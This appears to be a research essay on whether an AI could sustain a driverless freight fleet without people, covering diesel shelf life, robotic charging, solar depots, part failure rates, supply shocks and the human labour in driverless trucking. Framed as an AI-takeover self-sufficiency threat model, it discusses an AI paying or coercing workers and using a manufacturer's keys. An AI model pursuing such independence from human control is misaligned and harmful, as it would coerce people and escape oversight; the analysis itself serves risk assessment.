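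Refilling a depot's fuel tank depends on a long chain of human work. Crews keep the wells and pipelines running, and operators monitor the refinery, a continuous high-temperature process that would presumably shut itself down fairly soon if nobody responded to its alarms. At the terminal, a driver loads a tanker, takes it to the depot and connects a hose. Delivery can fail even when fuel is plentiful, as it has during strikes in several countries. A driverless tanker could make the trip, but someone would still have to connect the hose.

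If everyone were gone, there would be plenty of fuel for a small fleet. The United States usually holds about 100 million barrels of diesel and heating oil. Ten thousand trucks driving 500 miles a day would burn about 770,000 gallons a day, so the stock would last about 15 years.

The diesel wouldn't keep that long. It reacts slowly with oxygen to form gum and sediment. Water condenses in the tank, and microbes grow where it meets the fuel and clog the filters. A common rule of thumb gives untreated diesel six to twelve months, less in hot places or if it contains biodiesel. Clean, cool, dry storage and stabilising additives can extend this to several years, but somebody has to test the fuel, drain the water and filter it. FERC found grid companies doing this for their emergency generators, and some bought fuels with a long shelf life. Without that care, the fleet's diesel would spoil well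 before it ran out, though it would deteriorate gradually, and an engine may burn poor fuel for some time before its filters block.

### Plugging in and filling up

The last step in supplying either electricity or fuel is connecting the charger or pump to the vehicle. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars still largely depended on workers to plug them in several times a day, according to Electrek's *Rocsys unveils hands-free charging system for robotaxis, raises $13M*. Contractors including Moove, Avis and Lyft's Flexdrive ran depots for Waymo in different cities.

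Rocsys, a Dutch-American company, wants to replace that labour with the M1, a robotic arm on an overhead rail that can serve up to ten parking bays. It finds and opens the car's charging port, inserts the plug and removes it after charging. The system was in pilot use in April 2026, and large-scale rollout was due to begin in 2027 for a robotaxi company that Rocsys didn't name, according to Axios' *Rocsys unveils robotic robotaxi charging system* (2026). Rocsys plans to support thousands of charging bays within five years. It has also used its technology in ports and demonstrated it with a self-driving electric truck, according to Electrek. These uses are closer than robotaxis to the cargo transport an AI would need.

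Rocsys claims that over 99.9% of its robots' attempts to plug in succeed. If 3,000 cars charged three times a day, that would leave up to nine failures a day. Ten trucks charging once a day would have one failure about every 100 days. The effect on an unattended depot depends on the kind of failure, which the company hasn't described. Failures hardly matter if the arm simply tries again, but if one leaves a plug jammed or the arm broken, a ten-truck depot with a single robot would last a few months.

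Rocsys also advertises a gain of up to 75% in what existing staff can do. Even at the full 75%, a depot that needed 70 workers would still need 40. Those 40 would presumably include whoever repairs the robots, since there seems to be no public account of who services them.

Wireless charging replaces the plug with a coil in the ground that passes energy to a coil under the vehicle, with no moving parts to jam. Tesla's Cybercab, which went into production in February 2026, charges this way. Wireless charging requires a vehicle built or refitted for it, and a heavy truck needs far more power than a taxi. Nobody seems to have published how many wireless bays a driverless fleet uses every day, or how often they break down.

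Automated refueling with liquid fuel is further behind. Companies have tried robotic arms at filling stations and on mining trucks, but there seem to be no public reports from 2025 or 2026 of a driverless road fleet that relies on one.

Within a few years, commercial pressure will probably reduce the need for workers to plug in cars. RoboDock, a start-up selling a rival robot, puts charging labour and overhead at about $900,000 per depot per year in its company description at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. RoboDock has an incentive to estimate high, but even half that amount would pay for a lot of machinery. The robots will work only at depots, so they wouldn't have helped the cars whose batteries ran flat in the San Francisco crowds on 4 July.

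### Failures that spread

The figures so far are mostly upper limits, because each assumes that one thing fails and everything else keeps working. In a real collapse, one failure causes the next. Gas plants need pipeline pressure, and some of the compressors that maintain it run on electricity. Una recounts that the August 2003 blackout in North America took out more than 265 power plants within a few hours, while operators worked hard to contain it. Grid control also needs a communication network that itself depends on the grid, and *The consequences of large scale blackouts* describes this loop as making both more vulnerable.

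If the depot's pump runs on mains electricity, the fleet can't reach its 13 days of diesel once the grid fails. Each truck would then have only the 200 gallons it carries, enough for 1,300 miles, or less than three days. One organisation in the FERC study had noticed that the pumps that fill the delivery tankers also need backup power, and that the doors of the garages where the tankers are parked may need it too.

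An AI's own data centres could add to the strain on the grid. In February 2025, a transmission fault in eastern North America caused data centres' demand to drop by 1.8 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive, and the rest of the grid had to absorb the change.

Some of these dependencies are easy to remove. For example, a small solar panel and a battery could power a pump that dispenses diesel. Finding all of the dependencies in advance is harder, because a supply calculation includes only the ones its author thought of.

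### A depot with its own panels

The obvious alternative to the main grid is a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels, batteries and automatic controls. According to National Geographic, microgrids could keep supplying power with little human involvement after the main grid had failed.

Ten electric heavy trucks, each driving 500 miles a day, could run on about two football pitches of solar panels, plus the gaps between rows. A loaded truck might reasonably use 2 kWh a mile, or 1,000 kWh over 500 miles. In a place that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, 200 kW of panels would produce that much before losses. If the panels and inverters lose 15%, storage 10% and charging another 10%, the depot needs about 290 kW per truck. Ten trucks would need 2.9 MW, or around 14,500 square metres of panels.

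Five hours of full sun a day is an average for a sunny place. In a dark northern winter with 1.5 hours, the same panels would power each truck for only 150 miles a day. Storage is the other expense, because a truck that works in daylight and charges at night needs over 1,100 kWh of depot batteries. A driverless truck could instead drive at night and charge around noon, but few trucks carry 1,000 kWh of batteries, so many would have to recharge at a second depot along the way.

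Solar panels alone don't let a depot run without the grid. Most ordinary solar inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, switch off when the grid fails so that they don't electrocute repair crews. To keep using its panels during an outage, the depot needs equipment that can set its own voltage and frequency.

The equipment also wears out. Solar panels are the smallest problem because they have no moving parts and typically lose around half a percent of their output a year. Inverters often last 10 to 15 years and batteries about as long, after which the fleet needs replacements. Suppose a depot has many small inverters, each failing at random once in ten years on average, and nobody replaces them. After one year 90% are still working, and after five years 61%. A depot built with 30% more inverter capacity than it needs would fall short after 2.6 years, and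 one built with twice what it needs would fall short after 6.9.

Each side of this argument is therefore right about a different period. A well-built solar depot could plausibly outlast the grid by years, long enough for an AI to do a great deal. But it couldn't run indefinitely without replacement parts and some way to install them, and Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that can keep going indefinitely.

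The inverter calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which battery fires give reason to doubt. In January 2025 a 300-megawatt battery site in the United States overheated during routine testing and was effectively destroyed. Utility Dive reported that NERC considers permanent losses on that scale exceedingly rare at other kinds of plant, but doesn't regard battery fires as a significant threat to the grid as a whole. A grid that loses one site can draw on others, but a depot with a single battery building would lose its whole night's supply. A careful designer would therefore divide the cells among several containers, spaced far enough apart that a fire couldn't spread between them.

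## Spare parts, sensors and chips: wear rates and supply shocks

The trucks that charge at a solar depot wear out much faster than its inverters. In 2025 American trucks went an average of 36,891 miles between breakdowns or unscheduled repairs, according to Fleet Maintenance's *M&R cost per mile rose nearly 9% in 2025* (2026). A truck driving 500 miles a day covers that distance in 74 days, so a fleet of ten would have about one breakdown or unscheduled repair a week.

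If every breakdown permanently disabled a truck, half the fleet would be lost in 51 days and under 1% would be left after a year. But the count presumably includes minor faults that needn't stop a truck in an emergency. If only one breakdown in ten is permanently disabling, which is a guess, about 61% of the trucks would still be running after a year.

Even that may be optimistic, because the figures come from fairly new trucks that mechanics look after. The average truck was 3.6 years old, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), an annual survey by the trucking industry's research institute. The survey's average costs and mileage imply that owners spent about $22,800 per truck on repairs, maintenance and tyres in 2025. Each truck also had a driver, who could hear a failing bearing or feel a soft tyre before the truck broke down.

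### What wears out

Most public reliability figures for self-driving hardware come from the companies that sell it. WeRide (2025), a Chinese robotaxi company, advertises an average of 120,000 to 180,000 hours between failures for its driving computer. LSLiDAR, a lidar manufacturer, claims 100,000 hours for its "hybrid solid-state" units, ten times the figure for traditional mechanical lidar. The other service lives in this table are rules of thumb for vehicles in normal use.

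| Part | Typical life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Truck tyres | 100,000 to 300,000 miles, depending on the axle | Estimate |
| Taxi tyres | 30,000 to 50,000 miles | Estimate |
| Brake pads and linings | 75,000 miles or more on an electric taxi; several hundred thousand on a highway truck | Estimate |
| Mechanical lidar | 10,000 hours between failures | LSLiDAR |
| Hybrid solid-state lidar | 100,000 hours between failures | LSLiDAR |
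| Camera | 10 years or more, unless something hits the lens | Estimate |
| Sensor-cleaning gear | Years for pumps and nozzles; days to weeks for a tank of fluid | Estimate |
| Driving computer | 120,000 to 180,000 hours between failures | WeRide |
| Drive battery | 1,500 to 3,000 full charges, or 10 to 15 years | Estimate |

An average of 120,000 hours between failures is a failure rate for computers still within their design life, so it doesn't mean that a computer will run for 14 years. At 5,000 hours of driving a year, about 4% of them would fail annually. WeRide built the computer for 10 years or 300,000 km. City taxis on two shifts cover 70,000 to 100,000 miles a year, according to *Autonomous Cars Need Million-Mile Reliability* (McElroy, 2016), so they would pass 300,000 km in two to three years. Many computers would presumably keep working after that, but nobody outside the company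 knows how many.

WeRide advertises a failure rate below 50 per billion hours for the same computer, or less than one failure per 20 million hours. That rate can't cover the same failures as the 120,000-hour figure, and probably covers only the most dangerous ones.

Design lives for whole vehicles vary a lot. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, designed its driverless light truck for 600,000 km or 20,000 operating hours, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. At 5,000 hours a year, it would reach the hour limit in four years. Aurora's second-generation trucks have a design life of a million miles, or five and a half years at 500 miles a day (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). Aurora unveiled them in July 2026, so nobody will be able to check that design life in service for years.

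Dirt on the sensors can stop a truck much sooner than a sensor failure. Aurora's trucks clean their sensors with small jets of water and air, InsideEVs reported, and Waymo (2026) describes built-in cleaning systems that keep rain, grime and ice off its cameras. If washing all the sensors takes a fifth of a litre, a 20-litre tank holds enough for 100 washes, which a truck on a salted winter road might use in a couple of days. Refilling the tank is easy, but a person or a machine has to do it.

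### Where the parts come from

Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, starts out as an electric vehicle from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely. It reaches the United States without sensors, computers or connectivity, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo adds its own at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, with the supplier Magna. The sheet metal, battery and cabin remain Zeekr's, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*, so a car with a worn-out battery or a crushed door may need a part from China.

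Tariffs have made Waymo's Chinese-built vehicles expensive but haven't stopped the company from importing them. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate that tariffs raise the cost of a $38,000 vehicle to about $78,000, before Waymo adds roughly $20,000 of driving equipment. Waymo had imported more than 3,200 of these vehicles, according to AutoTechInsight (2026). If Congress banned Chinese-built vehicles, Waymo could turn to the Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia, but Waymo was still testing that car in September.

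Waymo's older robotaxis are Jaguar I-PACEs, which Jaguar no longer makes. Once Waymo has used up any unfinished cars it holds, that part of the fleet can only shrink. Waymo must know more than most about keeping a discontinued vehicle on the road, but its experience doesn't show whether a fleet could run without new spare parts, because Jaguar presumably still supplies them.

The driving computer has a longer chain of suppliers. WeRide's robotaxi uses a unit from the Chinese company Lenovo, built around two NVIDIA chips that use processor designs from the British company Arm. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. A fleet can replace Lenovo's unit with another company's if it has compatible software, but few factories in the world could make the chips.

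The lidar industry is more concentrated in China. Hesai, which calls itself the world leader in automotive lidar by market share, has factories in China and Thailand. It designs some of its own chips, but said in its annual report for 2025 that it also relies on suppliers outside China. Hesai says some of its exports to the United States face a 50% tariff. Not all American fleets depend on Hesai, because Waymo and Aurora design their own lidar.

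Aurora's fleet uses no Chinese vehicles but still has suppliers in several countries. International builds the tractors, and Roush, an American engineering firm, fits them out. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer with its main factories in Thailand, makes the driving hardware. The German supplier AUMOVIO is due to start producing the next version in 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

### Four supply shocks

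Governments and markets have cut off some of these parts for real, though never all of them at once.

| Shock | What firms couldn't get | First stoppages in vehicle plants | How firms coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage, 2021 | Mostly older, cheap control chips | Around the start of 2021, months after carmakers had cancelled chip orders | Left out features, parked unfinished vehicles, kept old trucks longer |
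| China's rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Certain rare earths and magnets, used in electric motors | Within about two months | Applied for licences, closed plants briefly |
| Nexperia dispute, October 2025 | Simple transistors and diodes | After about three weeks | Used up stocks, cut output, looked for other suppliers |
| US connected-vehicle rule, 2025 onwards | Chinese connectivity and automated-driving technology | None at Waymo | Imported vehicles without the restricted parts |

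The Nexperia dispute caused the quickest stoppages, over some of the simplest chips in a car. Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. On 4 October 2025, after the Dutch government placed Nexperia under special oversight, China restricted exports of the chips the company makes there, according to Just Auto. Honda cut production in the United States and Canada on 27 October and stopped its Mexican plant a day later, CBT News reported. Output at its Ontario plant fell by half.

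Nexperia held only 5% of the car industry's market for such chips, but other suppliers couldn't make up for the lost supply until 2026, according to Caixin Global (2025). Carmakers can't immediately switch to a similar transistor because they normally have to test and approve each replacement. On 29 October, European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production within days, although Mercedes had enough chips for the short term (Transport Topics, 2025).

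The supply disruption also continued after the first political decisions. Nexperia stopped sending wafers, the discs that are cut into chips, to its Chinese plant because the plant's managers refused to pay for them. The plant had cut and packaged about half of the company's volume before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). Honda found enough chips to restart in North America, but then announced stoppages in Japan and China around the New Year. Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan* linked these to the same dispute. Honda later extended the halt at three Chinese plants to 19 January 2026, but did not directly blame Nexperia for the extension, according to *Honda Extends China Plant Closures on Nexperia Chip Shortages*.

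Under the rare-earth controls, exporters needed a licence from April 2025 to ship a range of minerals and magnets that come largely or only from China. Hesai warned investors that it was not yet clear how easy the licences would be to get. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that May because of a magnet shortage. A truck already on the road doesn't consume the magnets in its motors, so such a shortage would affect it only when a motor failed.

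The American rule on connected vehicles gave companies much more warning. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, and its first bans apply to 2027 models. The rule explicitly excludes lidar. Waymo complies by buying only the bare vehicle from Zeekr. But Rhodium Group, a research firm, argued that Washington can use the rule to turn a Chinese company anywhere in the world, or even a multinational with operations in China, into a supply-chain liability.

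All four shocks hit factories, which keep small stocks of most parts and stop when one is missing. A finished truck already contains its transistors. No reports have emerged of trucks or robotaxis parked in large numbers because of any of these shocks, so they are much better evidence of how fast a fleet can grow than of how fast it shrinks as vehicles fail.

The effect on repairs is more relevant, and it was milder. In 2022, after the chip shortage, a lack of parts and higher pay for technicians raised American fleets' repair and maintenance costs by 12%, to 19.6 cents a mile, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Fleets couldn't get enough new trucks, so they kept old ones running, and the average age of trucks rose.

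Something similar happened in 2025 for commercial reasons. Fleets put off buying new trucks and drove each existing truck 4% further than the year before. ATRI found minimal harm, because the trucks were still young and many others were parked for lack of freight, though repair costs per mile rose by 8.6%. This suggests that a fleet can skip a year of new vehicles without much trouble, but these fleets still had mechanics and could buy parts.

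### A fleet with no new parts

In a hypothetical large fleet, lidars fail at an invented rate of 20% a year and driving computers at an invented rate of 10%. Each truck needs one of each to run, and there are no spares. The share of trucks still running after *t* years is *e*^(−0.3*t*), or about 41% after three years.

But most of the dead trucks still contain a working part. The computer from a truck with a dead lidar can replace the dead computer in another truck. If somebody makes these swaps promptly, the fleet shrinks only as fast as its lidars fail, and at least *e*^(−0.6) of the trucks, about 55%, can still be running after three years.

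The 55% is a minimum because a lidar on a parked truck hardly wears. If nobody swapped anything until the end of the third year, about 60% of the lidars would still work, since many would have sat idle for part of that time. The fleet would have carried less cargo in the meantime.

Swapping parts between trucks helps more when each truck has many different parts whose failure would stop it. With ten critical parts, each failing at 5% a year, only 22% of the trucks would last three years without swaps, while a very large fleet that swapped parts could keep close to 86% running. The benefit of swapping is probably the best reason to doubt that a fleet would collapse soon after its spare parts ran out.

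The model assumes that parts fail at random. This suits electronics better than tyres and bearings, which tend to wear out at similar mileages. If every truck in a fleet needs tyres in the same month, there are no good tyres to take from other trucks. A shared design fault would have the same effect on lidars or computers.

For ordinary parts, though, there are far more donor trucks than driverless ones. The ATRI survey covered 5.2% of American tractor-trailers, which implies a total of about 3.5 million. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If people were gone, a fleet of that size could take brakes, bearings and tyres from thousands of abandoned trucks for each one it ran, as long as the parts fitted and hadn't deteriorated. Its lidars and computers could come only from the few vehicles that use the same ones. If people were still around and wanted their trucks,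 even ordinary parts would be hard to get.

### Who makes the swap?

A mechanic can move a lidar from one truck to another fairly easily, but someone first has to find out which part has failed and bring the two trucks together, even if one broke down 200 miles from the depot. After bolting the lidar on, the mechanic has to calibrate it, because a small error in its angle makes a distant car appear to be in the wrong lane. The software may also reject a replacement computer that the maker registered to a different truck. An AI with the maker's keys could get the computer accepted and could probably diagnose the fault, but it would still need a person or robot to do the rest.

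The amount of repair labour needed depends on the part. In the lidar and computer example, 100 trucks would need only about 23 swaps over three years, or one every seven weeks. But if each of those trucks has 18 tyres that last 200,000 miles on average and drives 500 miles a day, the fleet needs four or five new tyres every day. Routine, low-tech work would therefore take up far more of a repair robot's or coerced mechanic's time than the electronics would.

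Battery-swap stations in China already routinely replace an electric car's drive battery with a charged one in a few minutes, without a mechanic touching the car. The batteries are designed for this, and people maintain the stations. Manufacturers could presumably design lidars, computers and wheels for robots to change in a similar way. Today's trucks, with their rusty bolts and awkward cable clips, are harder for robots to work on, and people currently do the work cheaply enough that fleets have had little reason to automate it.

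### Stockpiles, simpler trucks and printed parts

The obvious way to prepare is to buy spares in advance. If a fleet of 100 trucks had lidars that failed at 20% a year and replaced every failed unit, it would use 60 on average over three years. To be 95% sure of having enough, it would need 73. A fleet of ten would need ten, which is more per truck because chance matters more in a small fleet. A company could afford this, and so could an AI that had a few years to prepare and controlled some money.

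Stored parts still age. Rubber hardens and batteries lose capacity. A tyre might last six to ten years on a shelf, and a drive battery perhaps a decade if something keeps it partly charged. Electronics can last longer in a cool, dry building. A stockpile could therefore supply a fleet for years, but making it ten times bigger would not make it last ten times as long.

Simpler trucks would make the stockpile last longer. Electric trucks have no engine oil, fuel filters or exhaust treatment to maintain. Axios reported that Waymo's sixth-generation system has fewer sensors than the previous one, partly because each 17-megapixel camera can replace several weaker ones. A vehicle with fewer sensors has fewer sensor failures, but it may also be less able to operate when one fails.

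Whether a truck may keep driving with a broken sensor can matter more than how many sensors it has. If trucks have four lidars, each failing at 5% a year, 55% are still running after three years if they must stop when any lidar fails, compared with 90% if they can run on three. A company has good reasons to choose the stricter rule on a road full of people. An AI moving chips on an empty highway might accept the extra risk, or drive more slowly.

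3D printing can make brackets, housings, ducts and some metal parts from a digital file, so one machine can replace a shelf of rarely needed spares. It helps much less with the parts that wear out most. A truck tyre is rubber cured under heat and pressure around steel cords. A wheel bearing needs very clean steel that is hardened, then ground until the rollers are round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. No ordinary 3D printer can make either part, or a driving computer's chip, which has billions of transistors. Printers also need powder or plastic, and they contain bearings and chips themselves.

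Salvage could delay the need for new chips, at least simple ones. In April 2022 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, told investors that a large industrial company had resorted to buying washing machines for their chips. An AI that controlled only a few hundred trucks might get many transistors this way. It would not get the main processor, because few other products contain it.

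A fleet that has to run indefinitely will eventually need factories for both bearings and chips. Bearings are easier to make, because the methods are old and many countries have plants. A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build and bring into production, even with experienced engineers, and some of what those engineers know has never been written down.

If an AI took five years to get such a factory working, its trucks would have to run on existing parts until then. At the invented failure rates for lidars and computers, 22% of the trucks would still be running after five years without swapping parts between trucks, and 37% with swapping. The AI would therefore have to start with about four and a half trucks for every one it needed at the end, or fewer than three if a person or machine could move the parts.

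## Operating records of driverless trucking: depots, short hauls and inspections

An AI with a warehouse of spare lidars would still have to get them to its trucks. Driverless trucks now carry real cargo between Texas cities, but people still do almost all the work at each end of the trip.

### Who hauls freight with nobody aboard

Aurora has the longest public record. Aurora (2026) told investors in July that its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 "driverless" miles by the end of June, with every load on time and no collision that the company attributed to its driving system. But someone was in the cab for most of those miles. The truck maker PACCAR asked for observers to return a couple of weeks after the first runs in May 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora stopped using observers by switching to another maker's tractors,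 which were running with nobody behind the wheel by late July 2026. The observers weren't there to drive, but they could presumably deal with a flat tyre or a police officer, so the total is weaker evidence that trucks can run without people than it seems.

Aurora's punctuality record also needs careful reading, because a load that the company held back or gave to a human driver because of a storm presumably doesn't count as late. Bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Aurora has since approved its trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind.

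Aurora's driverless fleet is small. It had three trucks in July 2025 (Aurora, 2025) and ten that December, then shrank while the company prepared a new model. In July 2026, Aurora expected to have 20 to 25 driverless trucks by the end of September and 200 by the end of the year. This rise of at least eightfold in three months may be feasible, because Aurora's results statement said it expected its fitting-out contractor to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, or about 250 a quarter (Aurora, 2026). The network had ten driverless routes across the southern "Sun Belt" in July 2026 (Aurora, 2026), though Aurora seems to count each direction separately.

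Kodiak, Aurora's best-known American rival, already hauls sand with nobody aboard on private oilfield roads in West Texas. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) rated the safety case for its public highway service 93% ready and promised a launch by the end of the year. The service had not launched by 1 December, according to Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*. Carriers have ordered more driverless trucks than are now operating. Guthrie (2026), in *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*, reported an order from the carrier DTL Transport in October. Aurora's largest order, for 500 trucks, began as a memorandum of understanding with the carrier Hirschbach, and deliveries are due to start in 2027.

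Volvo's autonomous trucking unit hauls freight in Aurora-equipped trucks that still carry a person, whom it plans to remove in the first quarter of 2027. Bot Auto, a Houston start-up, ran a truck on public roads in Houston with nobody aboard in the summer of 2025. Waabi, a Canadian company, planned to launch in Texas by the end of that year but missed the date. The two leading companies, Kodiak AI and Aurora, are at an earlier stage in California. Kodiak got a permit in August to test with drivers (Kodiak AI, 2026), and Aurora has applied for one.

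Several Chinese companies, including Pony.ai, have tested highway convoys in which a person drives the first truck and driverless trucks follow it. One person can then move several loads and help if a follower gets stuck, but the convoy can't run without that person. Thousands of small driverless vans also deliver parcels on Chinese city streets. Their work is closer to local delivery than to long-distance haulage, and people generally load and unload the vans.

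### One load from Dallas to Houston

Aurora's first driverless route ran about 240 miles from Dallas to Houston. In hub-to-hub trucking, the driverless truck runs only between two depots near the highway. Human drivers haul the freight to the first depot and from the second, in short trips called drayage.

Suppose a forklift driver at a warehouse in Dallas fills a trailer with goods on pallets. Somebody braces the pallets with bars or straps, shuts the doors and fits a numbered seal. A local driver backs a tractor under the front of the trailer until a steel pin locks into the tractor's coupling plate, then climbs out, connects two air hoses and an electrical cable, and winds up the trailer's legs. One hose supplies the air that holds the trailer's parking brakes off, and the other carries the signal to brake. Without air the parking brakes lock, so the trailer normally can't leave until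 somebody has connected the supply hose.

The local driver takes the trailer to the depot and disconnects it. Depot workers couple it to the driverless tractor, inspect both vehicles, fill the tank and clean the sensors. The company then approves the launch. The truck drives itself to Houston, including the seven miles between the highway and the depot.

Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) cites those miles as an example of the street driving its system has already mastered. In Houston, another local driver collects the trailer and takes it to the customer, whose staff unload it.

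No one seems to have published a count of the human work in such a trip. The count below combines Aurora's descriptions with ordinary trucking practice, and the times are rough guesses.

| What a person does | Times per load | Minutes in all | Automated substitute | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the trailer | 1 | 60 | Robot forklifts, moving floors | In some warehouses |
| Secure the cargo, seal the doors | 1 | 10 | Close-fitting packaging, electronic locks | Partly |
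| Couple a trailer and its lines | 3 | 30 | Self-connecting couplings | Rarely, because tractor and trailer both need the fittings |
| Drive a short haul | 2 | 120 | Driverless trips to the customer's site | On Aurora's sand route; elsewhere mostly in preparation |
| Uncouple a trailer | 3 | 15 | Self-connecting couplings | Rarely |
| Inspect truck and trailer | 1 | 45 | Tyre and brake sensors, camera gates | As an aid to inspectors |
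| Fuel the truck | 1 | 15 | Robotic arm | Apparently not for driverless road trucks |
| Clean and check the sensors | 1 | 10 | Onboard jets of water and air | Yes, but people refill and check them |
| Approve the launch | 1 | 5 | Software | Unclear |
| Unload the trailer | 1 | 60 | Robot forklifts, moving floors | In some warehouses |

In total, people perform 15 tasks and work a little over six hours for a drive of about four hours. The count includes a fill-up on every trip, although a full tank would last five trips.

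Compared with an ordinary truck, whose driver goes from door to door, the hub model saves four hours of human highway driving but adds two couplings and two uncouplings, which take about half an hour in total. Longer routes save more driving for the same half hour of extra work. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which is over 1,000 miles, saves about 17 hours.

If the depot workers left, each truck would finish its trip and then wait for somebody to disconnect the trailer. With trucks spread evenly along the Dallas–Houston route, half would be idle after two hours and all of them after four. A driverless freight fleet can therefore stop running within the length of a single trip, long before it runs out of fuel or parts.

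If an AI could pay or coerce some people to stay, the same guesses can be used to estimate how many workers it would need. Aurora's trucks for the carrier Werner each average over 4,000 miles a week. At that rate, 200 trucks would need about 500 full-time workers for these jobs on 240-mile trips, but only about 120 on 1,000-mile trips, because each truck would arrive less often. The workers would also have to be in the right places, since a spare forklift driver in Dallas can't unload a truck in Houston.

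Roadside help isn't in the table because most trips don't need it. At the average rate for American trucks, Aurora's 440,000 miles would have included about 12 breakdowns or unscheduled repairs. Remote assistants can give a truck guidance, but they can't make physical repairs such as changing a tyre. It would be useful to know how many breakdowns and repairs there were and who did the work, but the company's headline figures don't include this.

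### The rules that put people there

American trucking law relies on a driver to check the truck before setting off. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors and the industry, designed an enhanced inspection programme to replace this check for driverless trucks and announced it in 2022. The carrier's own staff take a 40-hour course and pass an exam, then inspect each truck before it leaves and at set intervals on longer trips. The standard is stricter than for ordinary trucks, because a truck with any listed defect must stay where it is until somebody repairs it.

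In return, the truck can pass weigh stations without stopping. It reports electronically that it has passed its inspection and that its driving system is working, and officers stop it only if they notice an immediate danger or after a crash. The programme therefore replaces roadside inspectors' work with more work at the depot.

States decide whether to accept this arrangement. In 2026 Aurora began testing how its trucks drive through weigh stations, with human supervisors on board, which suggests that it doesn't expect every state to let them bypass the stations.

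Federal rules require the driver of a truck that has stopped on or beside a highway to set out warning devices, such as triangles, within ten minutes. Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a three-month waiver for its lights. Aurora has since run trucks with no observer, so in July 2026 it presumably still had similar permission or kept staff close to its routes to set out the devices.

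Keeping staff close would be expensive. Someone driving at 60 mph can reach a truck up to ten miles away in either direction within ten minutes, so a 240-mile route would need 12 people on duty at all hours to put out warning triangles. A regulator can remove the need for all 12 with one decision, even if the truck's abilities don't change.

Routine police stops need fewer people. The truck has to detect the patrol car and pull over, and the officer then speaks to the company by phone. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles and to give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to send the company a notice of a traffic violation. Somebody still has to open a sealed trailer if an officer wants to look inside.

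These are partial fixes to rules written for drivers. According to Aurora's first-quarter letter, the US transport secretary said in spring 2026 that work had begun on a single federal framework. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill in Congress for self-driving trucks, had only two cosponsors by February.

If everyone were gone, an AI could ignore all of this. Warning triangles would be pointless on an empty road, but inspections would still be useful. Suppose, using invented rates, that one departure in 100 has a defect that would strand the truck, and that an inspector catches four out of five of them. A truck making 17 trips a week would be stranded about every 30 weeks with inspections and every six weeks without them. A truck with no inspector probably needs either good sensors on its tyres and brakes or a fleet that can keep running without it.

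### Depots or loading docks?

Highways suit automation because they have no pedestrians or junctions, and one stretch looks much like another. Aurora cites this "self-similarity" of the interstate system to explain how it can open new routes quickly. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, observes that the job is mostly driving down the highway along a known route, yet self-driving trucks have seemed close to success for years without getting far.

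Warehouse yards vary much more. One has a blind corner at the gate, and another has a guard who sends trucks to a different door each day. Hubs let a developer avoid these yards and do fuelling, inspections and sensor checks at a few sites with trained staff.

The model also suits customers who want to keep their drivers. Hirschbach's chief executive said the driverless trucks would take the longer, less desirable routes. McLane, a restaurant supplier, began moving some of its loads on driverless trucks in early 2026, but its drivers still handle what its president called the "critical last mile". Human drivers can legally drive for only 11 hours in a shift, so a truck that doesn't need to rest has the biggest advantage on the longest routes.

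Developers are nevertheless extending driverless routes towards customers' sites. Running driverless trucks all the way to both warehouses would remove the two short hauls and four of the six coupling jobs. The Dallas–Houston load would then need nine human acts instead of 15, and about three hours and 40 minutes of human work. More than half of the remaining work would be loading and unloading.

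By February 2026, Aurora was running supervised deliveries to customers' sites, including loads of berries between Dallas and Laredo. It expected most of its revenue that year to come from trips between customers' facilities. The clearest example with nobody behind the wheel is a West Texas route for Detmar Logistics, which carries fracking sand between a mine at Monahans and Detmar's yard in Midland. About 48 of the route's 60 miles are on Interstate 20, and Aurora planned for trucks to run it more than 20 hours a day.

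In 2021 the American company Gatik had already begun running small trucks with nobody aboard on short dock-to-dock trips between two Walmart sites in Bentonville, Arkansas. So a company can clearly prepare a driverless vehicle for a particular yard. It is less clear how cheaply it can do so for a thousand yards, though Aurora says its software now builds parts of its maps with little or no human help.

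None of this removes the loading, and a truck that reaches the dock by itself still needs somebody to open its doors.

### Chips, fuel and spare parts as cargo

The three cargoes an AI would most need differ far more at the dock than on the highway.

| Cargo | How it travels | Equipment at each end | Hardest step for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose chips | Antistatic, moisture-proof bags inside cartons | Trolley or forklift, dry storage | Unpacking and fitting them without damage |
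| AI server racks | Upright crates with shock indicators | Level dock, pallet truck or lift | Moving a tall, heavy rack, then connecting power and cooling |
| Diesel | Tanker | Pumps, hoses, earthing cable, storage tank | Connecting the hose and stopping a leak |
| Spare parts | Pallets, cartons, loose tyres | Forklift, shelves, stock records | Finding and gripping hundreds of different shapes |

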